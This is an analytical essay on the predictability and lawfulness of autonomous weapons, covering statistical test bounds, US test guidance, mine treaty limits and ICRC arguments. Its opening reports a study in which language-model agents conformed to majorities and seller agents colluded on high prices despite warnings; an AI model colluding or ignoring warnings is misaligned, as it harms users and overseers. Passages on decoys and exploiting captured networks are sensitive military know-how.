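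Systems that see each other's answers can also lose their independence. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents in 15 scenarios, keeping the agents' roles, instructions and goals fixed and changing only how they interacted, such as who could communicate with whom. In repeated group discussions, the majority's view prevailed even when the agent in charge initially opposed it. In other scenarios, seller agents came to keep prices high without being told to, and warnings often failed to stop them.

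These agents traded and deliberated in simulations, and none controlled a weapon. The results are more relevant to software that helps staff choose targets than to version B, which does not take part in discussions. Suppose three such programs assess the same vehicle, and each sees the earlier answers. If their reports match, the commander may have little more evidence than the first report provided.

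## Who can predict the weapon

Whether a weapon is predictable depends on who is predicting, what information they have, and what they are trying to predict. Suppose an engineer and a commander are asked whether the invented munition will strike a tractor this afternoon. The engineer trained version B's neural network and knows how often it mistakes tractors for tanks, while the commander knows that it is ploughing season on the local farms. They may disagree even if each makes the best forecast possible with the information they have. They may still agree completely about whether the munition will stay inside its search area.

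### Understanding the weapon and predicting it

Understandability is how well a given person can grasp why a system does what it does. Holland Michel pairs it with predictability, writing that AI "should do what we expect it to do", and for intelligible reasons. A person can understand a system without being able to predict it, or predict it without understanding it. For example, Version B's engineers may understand exactly how training adjusts its weights and still be unable to predict how it will score a particular frame.

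How hard a weapon is to predict depends partly on who is predicting it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* distinguishes systems that nobody can understand from systems that an expert could understand but the user cannot. A soldier who has never seen version A's rules can predict its targets no better than version B's.

In the UNIDIR study *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Puscas argues that an interface gives people control only if it is easy to use and they have trained on it. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) describes the value of also showing people which raw data a system takes into account. For example, an operator who knows that a weapon's seeker responds only to heat has reason to worry that it will mistake a smouldering haystack for a target.

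A heavy workload can leave a well-trained operator with no time to use what they know about the software. Suppose a munition has a radio link and an abort button, and hits its target six seconds after selecting it. An operator who needs four seconds to check the picture can stop a wrong attack. If two munitions select targets at the same moment, checking both takes eight seconds, and the second one hits before the operator has finished checking it.

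Operators' trust in a weapon depends on their experience with it. They may stop checking after watching a hundred correct attacks, or abort attacks on real tanks after seeing a single bad mistake. Puscas expects AI to make both over-trust and under-trust worse. Displays that explain the AI's reasoning may help, but they also give the operator more to interpret.

### Designers, testers, operators and commanders

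Version A's designers can predict how the weapon will treat almost any object if they know its length, width and temperature, but they may not know that the local dairy delivers milk in 6-metre vans. Version B's designers know the training images and the network's layout, but they cannot work out from a description of a van what score the network will give it. Often the most useful thing they can tell a crew is what the training data left out, such as snow. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still lists the "black box" nature of AI as a technical challenge.

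Testers know how the weapon performed in the scenes they chose. For version A, they add little to what the designers know, apart from finding programming errors and sensor faults. With version B, a tester who has watched thousands of runs may predict the next one better than the engineer who wrote the training program, but that advantage depends on what the tester thought to include in the tests. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 demonstration in which a sensor company boasted that its algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The video marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets, an error that a test limited to vehicles would not have revealed.

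Operators rely on experience and whatever the display shows them. Version A could show its four checks, so that an operator watching a trial sees that a vehicle is 6 metres long, has a hot engine and will trigger a dive. Version B could show a score of 0.93 and perhaps a map of the pixels that raised the score most. The operator can tell from the score that the weapon will dive, but not whether the same vehicle would score 0.93 from the other side. Long practice with one version can partly make up for this, if the operator finds out afterwards what each target was.

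Commanders know the mission and its surroundings but rarely know the software. According to the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black*, they have traditionally relied on states not to acquire unlawful weapons, and have therefore trusted the weapons they were issued. The article predicts that states will treat AI as more or less trustworthy depending on its function and the likely consequences of a mistake. A commander would then need to know how far to trust a particular version of a system, and for which tasks.

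A commander can make a useful forecast without reading the weights. Suppose the commander puts the chance of a tractor entering the munition's view at 60% because of the ploughing, and version B has a 4% chance of attacking it, based on test records. The chance of a wrong strike on the tractor is then 0.6 × 4%, or 2.4%. An engineer using the original plan's 10% chance of a tractor would get 0.4%. Both would get zero for version A, because the tractor is too short.

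Britain's policy allows this division of knowledge. *The UK's AI Principles*, from King's Centre for Military Ethics, quotes a requirement that "relevant individuals" appropriately understand AI systems, to a level that varies with the role and the system. A commander would find a table of error rates by vehicle type and weather more useful than a course on neural networks. But the commander has to receive the table, and it has to describe the version of the system on the launcher.

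### What an enemy can learn

An enemy starts with less information than anyone on the weapon's own side but also needs less, because a tank driver only has to find one way to survive, while the crew has to foresee every serious mistake. Suppose the munitions normally destroy 60% of the tanks they search for, and then ten tanks in a row survive under a new kind of netting. If the netting made no difference, the chance of all ten surviving would be 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. The drivers would have strong evidence that the netting works against version B, even without access to its weights.

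Version A is easier to fool once the enemy knows its rules. A wooden frame 7 metres long and 3 metres wide, with a stove at one end, passes all four checks. If nine such frames stand around one real tank, a munition that cannot tell them apart hits the tank one time in ten. The enemy can also hang warm fabric from a pole behind a tank so that it looks longer than 9 metres, and version A will not attack it.

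Capturing a munition removes much of version B's advantage. If engineers can extract a working copy of the network, they can test it on pictures of a thousand possible decoys and build the ones that score highest. They might then predict the weapon's behaviour better than the crew that launched it.

Armed forces want weapons that are predictable to themselves and to nobody else. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, uses "internal transparency" for what a military's own operators know about a system and "external transparency" for states' openness with others. States are much more willing to support internal transparency. They have reason to be cautious about external transparency, since details of how a system works can help an enemy interfere with it or corrupt its data.

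Secrecy only delays the enemy, who learns more about the weapon from every attack. It can also harm the side that uses the weapon. If crews aren't allowed to read a secret test report on version B's weaknesses, the enemy may discover those weaknesses before they do. Independent checking is difficult because outsiders face what *Conflict Contestable Military AI* calls a "double black box", in which the AI is opaque and the military around it is secretive. People who live in the search area are also worse off. A dairy that knew version A's rules could keep its vans indoors, but if the rules were published, the enemy would also know what to build.

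The other option is deliberate randomness, as in the drone that turns left or right by chance. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, warn that it makes a system less predictable. How much harder the system becomes for its own crew to predict depends on when the random choice happens. Suppose engineers write four sets of recognition rules that rely on different cues, and a computer picks one for each munition before launch. A decoy that satisfies only one set fools a quarter of the munitions. If the launcher shows the crew which set a munition carries, they can predict it as well as before. But the army must test all four sets and train crews on them, and munitions with the weaker sets will make more mistakes than those with the best one.

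Randomness in flight is much worse for the crew. If version B's threshold for a dive varies evenly between 0.85 and 0.95, the weapon attacks an object that scores 0.90 about half the time, and neither side knows when. Randomness is a bad way to decide whether to attack something that may be a tractor, though it may be acceptable for choosing whether to turn left or right over empty sea.

### How well people foresee a machine's mistakes

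Counting correct forecasts can overstate how well an operator predicts the weapon. Suppose version B misclassifies 50 of 1,000 objects. An operator who always expects it to be right is correct 95% of the time but foresees none of the mistakes. Another operator names 80 objects as likely mistakes, and the weapon misclassifies 30 of them. That operator is correct only 93% of the time but foresees 60% of the mistakes.

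In 2018 Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested whether people could predict the answers and failures of a network that answers questions about photographs. People improved with practice when they saw the network's real answer after each guess, but explanations of its answers did not help. This suggests that operators who have spent time with a system will predict it better than operators who only have a better display, at least when the new cases resemble the ones they practised on.

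Seeing how a system works can make its mistakes harder to notice. In 2021 Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments in which 3,800 people used simple models that estimate apartment prices. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at spotting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Similarly, an operator of version A who is busy confirming that a vehicle passes all four checks would correctly predict the dive, but might not notice that the vehicle is a delivery van.

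Most military experiments have not tested whether people can predict what a weapon will do. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) describes experiments run in Australia in 2024, in which people decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, sometimes with help from software that labels objects on a screen. In simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference to their choices. This is mildly reassuring about over-trust, but it does not show that the participants could have predicted when the labels would be wrong. Operators would also rely on the labels most in scenes that are hard to see.

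Bond, a human-factors researcher, compared low, medium and high levels of transparency in an automated system that helped people with a fishing task. More transparency did not change their performance or their awareness of the situation, but it increased their workload until they felt overwhelmed. Extra information is even less useful to a weapon operator who has six seconds to stop an attack.

### Whether to use a weapon that nobody can explain

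Kwik and Van Engers argue that a fully opaque weapon may be unlawful. Armies most want automation for complex and changing surroundings, where hand-written rules work badly, so designers turn to machine learning, which produces models that are hard to interpret. But under the law of war, commanders are expected to foresee the effects of an attack, and having no way to interpret the weapon hinders that.

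They write that a commander in combat needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in the situation at hand, and that knowing which inputs lead to which behaviour would probably be enough. They want developers to do most of the interpreting earlier and pass on the weaknesses they find. They cite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, where the operators were unaware of the system's weaknesses because these had received too little attention during design.

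That concession weakens their conclusion. If knowing a network's inputs and outputs is enough, thorough testing could make the network acceptable even though nobody can explain it, and the argument applies mainly to networks that nobody has tested properly. Their better point is that testing cannot cover every scene, so developers can use an explanation that exposes a shortcut to decide what to test next.

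Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, accepts that use of explanations but doubts that they help much in combat. Nobody can read explanations from a munition that has no radio link. Before launch, a list of everything that might affect its decisions would be either too long to use or incomplete. Even with an operator watching, an explanation can mislead. Wood cites an image classifier whose explanatory heat maps were almost identical for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

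Wood argues that people can predict things they cannot explain. A dog handler often knows what a military dog will do better than an animal psychologist who understands dogs in general, and Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog. By this reasoning, an army should train each system together with a dedicated handler. Wood adds that disasters can happen even when the technology is understandable. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Wood blames poor teamwork between people and machines, and says nothing suggests that the ship's systems were impossible to explain.

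The campaign group Article 36 takes nearly the opposite view, that people lose the ability to predict a system when they do not understand it well enough. The experiments with the question-answering network support Wood on familiar cases. Article 36 has the stronger argument on unfamiliar ones, because a handler who has used version B only over dry fields can infer little about how it will behave over snow, while someone who knew which cues it uses might foresee the trouble.

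The comparison with dogs also fails in two ways. A handler sees the dog after every task and learns from what it did, but a crew without a link may never find out what its munition hit. Retraining can also change how version B behaves overnight, and a dog's behavior does not change that suddenly. The munition is easier to know in one respect, because experience with one copy carries over to every other copy with the same weights. An army that wanted handlers in Wood's sense would have to retrain its networks less often or give crews time with each new version.

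*Trust in AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says that future commanders must understand artificial teammates well enough to challenge them. If a munition has no communications link after launch, commanders can challenge it only before launch, by deciding not to use it.

Wood and Andrew Rebera address that decision in their 2026 paper on practical judgment. They hold that commanders should not deploy an opaque system by default. They treat judgment as a finite resource that fatigue and stress use up and rest restores. A commander should consider an opaque system only when doing without it would leave too little judgment for the decisions ahead, and when predictable systems and other people cannot take over enough of the work. Even then, the commander should limit its use. In their example, a commander who expects attacks on several fronts could let a system intercept only incoming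 missiles and uncrewed aircraft. They add that superiors should take the decision away from officers who lack the character or experience to make it.

This rule is stricter than it first seems, because convenience alone never justifies using the weapon. But it requires commanders to judge their own exhaustion, which tired people do badly. It also leaves no reserve. Wood and Rebera say that someone who delegates tasks should finish the day with close to 0 judgment left on a scale from 100 to 0, or they delegated too much. If a day is as likely to be harder than expected as easier, a commander who plans to finish at exactly 0 will run out early about half the time.

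Good character cannot supply missing facts about the network either. A wise commander who knows nothing about version B's behaviour in snow can recognise that ignorance and hold the munition back, as Wood and Rebera recommend. A commander who wrongly believes that the tests covered snow has no such reason to hold it back. As a partial remedy, Kwik and Van Engers propose approving a weapon only with written instructions on when crews may not use it. People with time and test records can then rule out use over snow months before a tired commander has to decide.

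## Stating predictability as a probability

Instructions about when crews may use a munition depend on what its manufacturer can promise about it. A definite promise has the form "in situation X, the weapon does Y". A probabilistic bound has the form "in conditions C, the weapon fails in fewer than a fraction p of uses", stated with confidence level c.

Version A's rules reject everything longer than 9 metres, so its engineers can promise that it will not dive on a 10-metre combine harvester, provided it measures the harvester's length accurately enough. The seeker estimates length from the aircraft's altitude, so if the altimeter reads 15% too low, the harvester appears to be 8.5 metres long and may pass every check. The engineers therefore also need a bound on how often the altimeter is that far wrong.

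Version B's engineers can guarantee its behavior only on precisely defined sets of images, such as slight variations of one frame. For harvesters in general, they have to count mistakes in tests, which gives them only a bound on the error rate. Some behavior of a weapon that uses machine learning can still be guaranteed if hand-written code controls the final output, as when a fixed limit keeps an aircraft inside its search area.

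The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats hand-written AI as ordinary software, for which standard test methods work, and concentrates on machine learning. Aircraft testers know from physics to expect abrupt changes near the speed of sound. For most learned systems, according to the guidebook, no theory predicts where such changes will occur, and they can occur anywhere in the range of normal use.

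### How many tests a bound needs

Suppose the munition fails in a fraction p of uses, and each test is an independent random sample of those uses. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n tests without a failure want to know how high p could be before such a run became unlikely. If "unlikely" means a 5% chance, then

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

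For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

The 95% describes the method, not the individual munition. If 100 companies each submitted a design that fails in slightly more than 1% of uses, about five would pass all 300 tests and get a false bound. Much worse designs would rarely pass; one that fails in 3% of uses would do so about once in 9,300 attempts.

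A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. To get back to 1%, testers need 473 tests in total with only that one failure.

| Bound at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |

These numbers hold only if the testers choose one column before they start. Suppose they plan to pass a design if it has no failures in 299 tests, but after seeing one failure they add 174 more tests and pass it if all of those succeed. A design with a 1% failure rate then has a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

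Repeated attempts distort the result more. Suppose a developer retrains the network ten times, every version fails in 1% of uses, and each gets 300 fresh tests. The chance that at least one version passes all of its tests is 40%. Testers who know about all ten attempts can correct for them by requiring each version to complete about 530 tests without a failure, which keeps the chance that any version passes below 5%.

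Reusing the same test images is even worse, because developers can adjust the network until it handles them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, therefore requires an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that testers withhold from developers.

The tests must also be independent. Version B's camera takes 30 frames a second, so ten seconds of video contain 300 frames. If they all show the same parked tractor, they amount to little more than one test. By the formula, one successful test shows only that the failure rate is below 95%.

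A bound also has to specify what counts as a use. With a failure rate of 0.1% per vehicle, the chance of at least one mistake over the 240 trucks in the earlier six-hour search of a town is 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰, or 21%.

The number of possible situations, on the other hand, doesn't affect how many random tests are needed. Three thousand random tests support a bound of 0.1% whether there are a million possible situations or a trillion, just as a poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, enemies and friendly forces could easily produce billions to trillions of combinations, and running a trillion tests at one a second would take nearly 32,000 years. But unlike pollsters, who can draw names from a list of voters, testers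 have no list of the situations that will arise in the next war.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s, replaces a network's single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. For the version of the seeker that sorts objects into armoured vehicles, trucks and buses, developers run the network on 99 labelled images that they kept out of training and note the score it gives each image's correct class. They rank these scores from highest to lowest and use the 95th as a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.04, the set for each new image contains every class that scores at least 0.04.

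An object with scores of 0.936 for armoured vehicle, 0.047 for truck and 0.017 for bus would get the set "armoured vehicle or truck". If the developers let the munition dive only when the set contains just "armoured vehicle", it does not dive at this object, even though the top score is above 0.9.

If the new object comes from the same mix as the 99 images, the score of its correct class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being in the first 95, in which case the set includes the correct class. This guarantee holds however bad the network is, but a bad network will produce large sets that rarely allow an attack.

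A crew instead needs a guarantee about how often the munition is right when it attacks. Suppose it classifies 1,000 objects and attacks only the 100 whose set is "armoured vehicle" alone. If 50 of the 1,000 sets omit the right answer, and 40 of those 50 are among the 100, the munition is wrong in 40% of its attacks, although 95% of all the sets are correct.

Developers can apply the same reasoning directly to wrong attacks. Suppose they run the network on 999 civilian vehicles and let the munition dive only on objects that score higher for "armoured vehicle" than all 999 did. The next civilian vehicle then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering an attack. That figure is an average over all the sets of 999 vehicles that the developers might have collected. For the particular cut-off in the munition, they can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.3%, which is again 3/n.

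Both figures assume that the next vehicle comes from the same mix as the 999. Conformal prediction also does not help with a harvester, because it draws its sets from the three known classes, and none of them is correct.

### When the tests do not resemble the war

Suppose version B fails on 0.1% of familiar scenes and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and its testers used only familiar scenes. If a distribution shift such as early snow makes 5% of the scenes in use unfamiliar, the overall failure rate is

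0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.095%

This is about 1.1%, or 11 times the rate in the tests. More than 90% of the failures come from the 5% of scenes that the testers left out. If they had drawn 3,000 scenes from the real mix, they would almost certainly have found the problem, because about 150 scenes would have been unfamiliar and about 30 of those would have produced failures.

| Share of unfamiliar scenes | Overall rate if 20% of them produce failures | Overall rate if all of them do |
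|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 20.1% |

A commander who knows nothing about how the munition performs on unfamiliar scenes can rely only on the last column. More tests on familiar scenes barely change the figures there. Even after 3 million such tests without a failure, the overall failure rate could be 5% if 5% of scenes are unfamiliar.

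A manufacturer can deal with snow honestly by excluding it from conditions C. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* takes this approach, defining assurance as grounds for confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope". It also makes assurance depend on retesting the system periodically or after particular events. One such event is an update to the network, after which the old bound no longer applies.

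A crew would learn more from separate bounds for different conditions than from one overall figure, but separate bounds require many tests. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three times of day make 60 combinations. Setting a 1% bound for each at 95% confidence takes about 18,000 tests in total, all without a failure, and on average up to three of the 60 bounds could still be wrong.

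Simulators make it practical to run that many tests, but the bound then describes the munition's performance in the simulator. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends running large numbers of simulated tests, then repeating some under realistic conditions to check that the results agree.

It also recommends Bayesian statistics, which let testers count earlier evidence. If they treat 200 successful simulated flights as equal to 200 real ones, they need only about 100 real flights for a bound of 1%. Whether they should depends on how good the simulator is. For example, simulated flights without haze provide no evidence of how the weapon performs in haze.

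### One flaw in every copy

Copies of version B share their mistakes, so a bound on the failure rate alone is not enough to distinguish occasional accidents from a rare disaster. If an army uses 1,000 munitions a day, a failure rate of 0.1% could mean about one failure a day, or it could mean that all 1,000 fail on the same day, in weather that occurs one day in 1,000.

Shared flaws also make tests less informative. If testers make 3,000 flights over ten days, and the day's weather decides whether the munitions fail, they have in effect run only ten tests. Ten days without a failure show only that failures occur on fewer than 26% of days.

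The usual fuse test avoids this problem because individual fuses differ. One may have a cracked seal and another a weak battery, so testers pick fuses at random from the production line. Copies of version B have identical weights, so testing the network in 300 munitions on one frame reveals no more than testing it in one. Testers have to sample scenes instead, but unlike a manufacturer with access to every fuse it makes, nobody has access to every scene that a munition will meet.

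### What American test guidance recommends

A bound on the average failure rate can hide rare but terrible failures. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems therefore says that learned systems will typically need separate tests of average and worst-case performance. The guidebook also warns that testing a learned system at a few chosen points and estimating what happens between them tends to overestimate how predictable it is. Engineers often use this method on physical systems, since a radar that works at 10 and 20 kilometres will probably work at 15. Version B, however, might recognise a tank from 500 and 1,500 metres and miss it from 1,200.

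The guidebook also warns that the errors of many learned systems follow no predictable statistical distribution. This is a serious problem for estimates between tested points. It affects the 3/n bound much less, because the bound requires only that the tests be independent random samples of use and assumes no pattern of errors across scenes.

To find the worst cases, the guidebook recommends searches that use the result of each test to choose the next. Such a search might find a failure that affects 1 scene in 10,000, which 3,000 random tests would have a 74% chance of missing. But because these searches target difficult scenes, the share of their tests that produce failures does not measure the failure rate in use. An army also needs random tests to estimate that rate.

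The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing partly addresses the changed mix of scenes. It requires independent test data that is realistic, includes examples unlike the training data and becomes more comprehensive over time. The unfamiliar examples can reveal a weakness, but testers still must estimate how often such scenes will occur in use. The manual excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures mature, so it does not cover flight controllers that learned by trial and error.

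Some developers forecast a system's reliability from how much it has improved in past tests. If the failure rate has fallen from 8% to 4% to 2% in successive rounds, they might expect 1% in the next. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes such growth curves but cautions that most of the underlying models don't account for changes in the environment. For example, a network that improved steadily over dry fields may do much worse in its first week over snow.

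The guidebook allows weaker evidence about a system's decisions if a validated safety program can override unacceptable ones. This is more reasonable when the safety program enforces a limit on the search area than when it checks target selection, because to check targets it would have to recognise harvesters itself.

Policy was still changing in 2026. In January, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), a memorandum from the Department of War (the new name for the Department of Defense), endorsed "continuous test and evaluation". Frequent testing suits software that changes often, but each new version of a network needs its own bound, and running 3,000 new tests a month would be a heavy workload. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that as of March the department planned to revise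 its weapons testing policies by the end of the year.

The Pentagon has been slow to carry out its existing plans for responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes an October GAO audit that found 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts for this work as of February. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that officials said AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. Some of the projects GAO surveyed were for target recognition and for countering camouflage. These findings concern responsible AI in general and do not show that any particular weapon missed its tests, but they are a reason not to assume that armies test as thoroughly as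 their manuals recommend.

### Numerical standards for missiles and mines

Armies already describe the accuracy of missiles with a probability. The circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the missiles land. If misses follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, the chance of landing more than a distance r from the aim point is 0.5^((r/CEP)²). With a CEP of 10 metres, 50% of missiles land within 10 metres, 94% within 20 and 99.8% within 30.

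The CEP also depends on conditions. A missile that steers by satellite may land far outside the circle if the enemy sends it false signals. The ICRC writes that users of precision-guided munitions must understand the guidance mechanism to judge whether an attack is lawful when the enemy uses countermeasures.

But a commander can use the CEP to work out where to expect the harm. Misses cluster around a point the commander chose, so the commander can check a map for houses within 30 metres of it. If version B mistakes a tractor for a tank, it could strike anywhere in a search area of 20 square kilometres. A failure rate of 0.2% is therefore much less useful for the munition than for the missile.

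Mines are a closer precedent because states have set limits on their failure rates by treaty. Under the technical annex of the 1996 Amended Protocol II, at most 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down, so that at most 1 in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days.

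Together these limits imply that if exactly 10% of the mines fail to destroy themselves, the backup may fail in at most 1% of those, since 10% × 1% is 0.1%. If the two mechanisms fail independently, engineers can test them separately. They need 29 tests without a failure for the first and 299 for the second. That makes 328 tests, compared with 2,995 for the whole mine, although the overall confidence is somewhat lower. The annex does not specify a number of tests or a level of confidence. A new standard for autonomous weapons would need to specify both, because otherwise a manufacturer could claim to meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 after ten successful tests.

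A fuse is only partly like learned recognition, because it fails in relatively few ways. Engineers can list most of the causes, such as damp, cold, corrosion and a hard landing, and test sample fuses under those conditions. If a timer works at −30 and +50 degrees, physics gives good reason to expect it to work at 10. Version B's engineers have no comparable list of what could make a tractor look like a tank, and success on two scenes does not guarantee success on one in between. The enemy also has little chance to tamper with a timer inside a mine but can easily change how a vehicle looks.

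The mine limits also cover only whether a mine switches itself off, so a mine that meets both can still kill a farmer on its first day. As the ICRC notes, most states judged the 1996 restrictions insufficient for anti-personnel mines and agreed in 1997 to ban them. The precedent shows that states can agree on numerical limits for a mechanism, but not that they would accept a numerical limit on the chance of hitting the wrong target.

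### Whether a commander can use a probability distribution

In October 2025 the ICRC objected to relying on probabilities for complex swarms and weapons that use machine learning. It wrote that nobody can know for certain how such systems will perform, so predictions must use "probability distributions tied to anticipated environmental inputs". It doubted that a commander could then reasonably anticipate the weapon's effects, and concluded that such weapons would probably be unlawful. The passage begins with swarms and ends with weapons based on machine learning, so it is unclear whether the ICRC meant to include a single munition with a frozen network.

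Taken literally, the objection would also apply to gunners, who rely on probability distributions, and to version A's crew, who do the same even though the seeker's rules are completely known. Elsewhere in the same paper, the ICRC asks that users predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", which allows for some uncertainty. It also suggests existing treaties, including the one that sets failure rates for mines, as a starting point for new rules.

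The objection is much stronger against the phrase "anticipated environmental inputs". A distribution based on the scenes developers anticipated can be badly wrong about other scenes, as the rise from 0.1% to 1.1% illustrates. More tests of the anticipated scenes would not correct this error.

An average can also mislead a commander about a particular attack, just as a well-calibrated confidence score can mislead a crew over snow. If each mission takes place entirely over either familiar or unfamiliar ground, the failure rate is 0.1% on most days and 20% on the others, never the average of 1.1%. A commander who cannot tell which rate applies may launch on a day when it is 20%. The ICRC requires users to make sure that every possible strike is lawful, and a low average failure rate over a year does not ensure this.

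The manufacturer can remove part of this difficulty by choosing conditions that a crew can check. A bound for "daylight, no snow, fields without farm machinery" is useful because a scout can confirm all three conditions before launch. If the bound instead applies to "scenes similar to the training data", the crew cannot tell whether it covers the scene below.

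## Which unpredictability the law of war forbids

Several rules in the law of war require commanders to foresee what an attack will do, at least well enough to limit the harm to civilians, but no rule requires a weapon to be predictable. The main requirements are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also regards them as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

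### Four rules that depend on foresight

States may not use weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Lawyers judge a weapon by how it performs in its normal or expected circumstances of use. A rocket that could land anywhere in a city fails this test even if engineers understand its motor perfectly, because the rule concerns outcomes.

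A weapon that passes can still be unlawful to use in a particular place. The ban on indiscriminate attacks covers attacks not aimed at a specific military objective, and attacks with a weapon that the user cannot aim or contain in the circumstances. According to the ICRC, a commander breaks this rule by activating a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or by activating a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it. A crew that launched version A over a road full of 6-metre delivery vans would break the rule even though its seeker is completely predictable. A crew that launched version B over snow with no test results for snow would also break it, even if the munition hit only a tank, because the crew would not know what else could trigger it.

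The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It also concerns the outcomes the commander can forecast at launch. Suppose in nine out of ten possible strikes the munition hits a tank on an empty road, and in the tenth it hits one in a market square and kills 20 people. The average is two deaths per strike, which a commander might consider acceptable for a tank. But the ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins at activation, so the strike in the square must be lawful on its own. The ICRC acknowledges that others define an attack differently, and someone who counted the whole mission as one attack could try to rely on the average.

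The ICRC requires that "any and all possible strikes" be lawful, but it narrows this by asking users to account for changes in circumstances that are relevant and reasonably foreseeable. Without that limit, the requirement would rule out almost every weapon, because no crew can exclude a one-in-a-million accident.

Finally, commanders must take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that targets are military, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. These duties govern the commander's process, not the software's. The ICRC adds that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If a piloted drone would let someone look at the target and call off the strike, the commander may have to use the drone instead.

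| Rule | What people must foresee | Outcome or process |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on indiscriminate weapons | Where force will land and how far its effects will spread in normal use | Outcome |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | The same, for this attack | Outcome, and what the attacker aimed at and knew |
| Proportionality | Civilian harm and military advantage | Outcome |
| Precautions | Which dangers the commander could still discover or avoid | The commander's process |

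### Whether using an opaque weapon is like firing blind

None of these rules mentions software, but the ICRC argued in October 2025 that they already prohibit some opaque weapons. Its argument has four steps:

1. A user must be able to direct a weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects.
2. Some autonomous weapons are so opaque that people cannot "understand, predict or explain" their output when lawyers review them, when soldiers use them, or both.
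3. A user in that position cannot direct the weapon or control its effects, so using it is "tantamount to blind firing".
4. A weapon that people can use only in this way is indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful without any new treaty.

The duty to direct a weapon is settled law. The claim that opacity makes this impossible is harder to defend, and it depends largely on how one reads the "or" in "understand, predict or explain". If a weapon is unlawful whenever any one of the three is missing, version B is unlawful even over ground where testers have flown it ten thousand times, because nobody can explain its scores. If all three must be missing, version B is unlawful only where nobody can usefully predict what it will do.

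The ICRC has not settled on one reading. In the same paper, it proposes a treaty ban on weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. That wording allows for degrees of understanding and concerns only effects. In a summary added in March 2026, the ICRC extends the proposed ban to weapons whose "functioning and effects" are too opaque, but it says only that opacity "potentially" makes a weapon indiscriminate by nature, a weaker claim than the original argument.

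The last step also needs more support. Launching version B over snow, where it hasn't been tested, may well be blind firing, but over dry fields its crew can rely on test results. If so, the launch over snow is an indiscriminate attack, but that doesn't make version B an indiscriminate weapon. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, notes in the Lieber Institute's June 2026 article that a weapons reviewer need not consider circumstances in which nobody intends to use the weapon. Version B could therefore pass review if the army's instructions rule out using it over snow.

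### Measured effects without an explanation

A defender of version B can accept the ICRC's legal premise and reject its conclusion, because people can measure a weapon's effects without explaining them. In the earlier example of a more accurate network, the chance of a wrong strike on the planned mission was 1.2% for version B and 5.8% for version A. If the law banned version B because its network is opaque, the crew would have to use a weapon almost five times as dangerous to truck drivers, even though the duty to choose weapons that reduce civilian harm favors version B.

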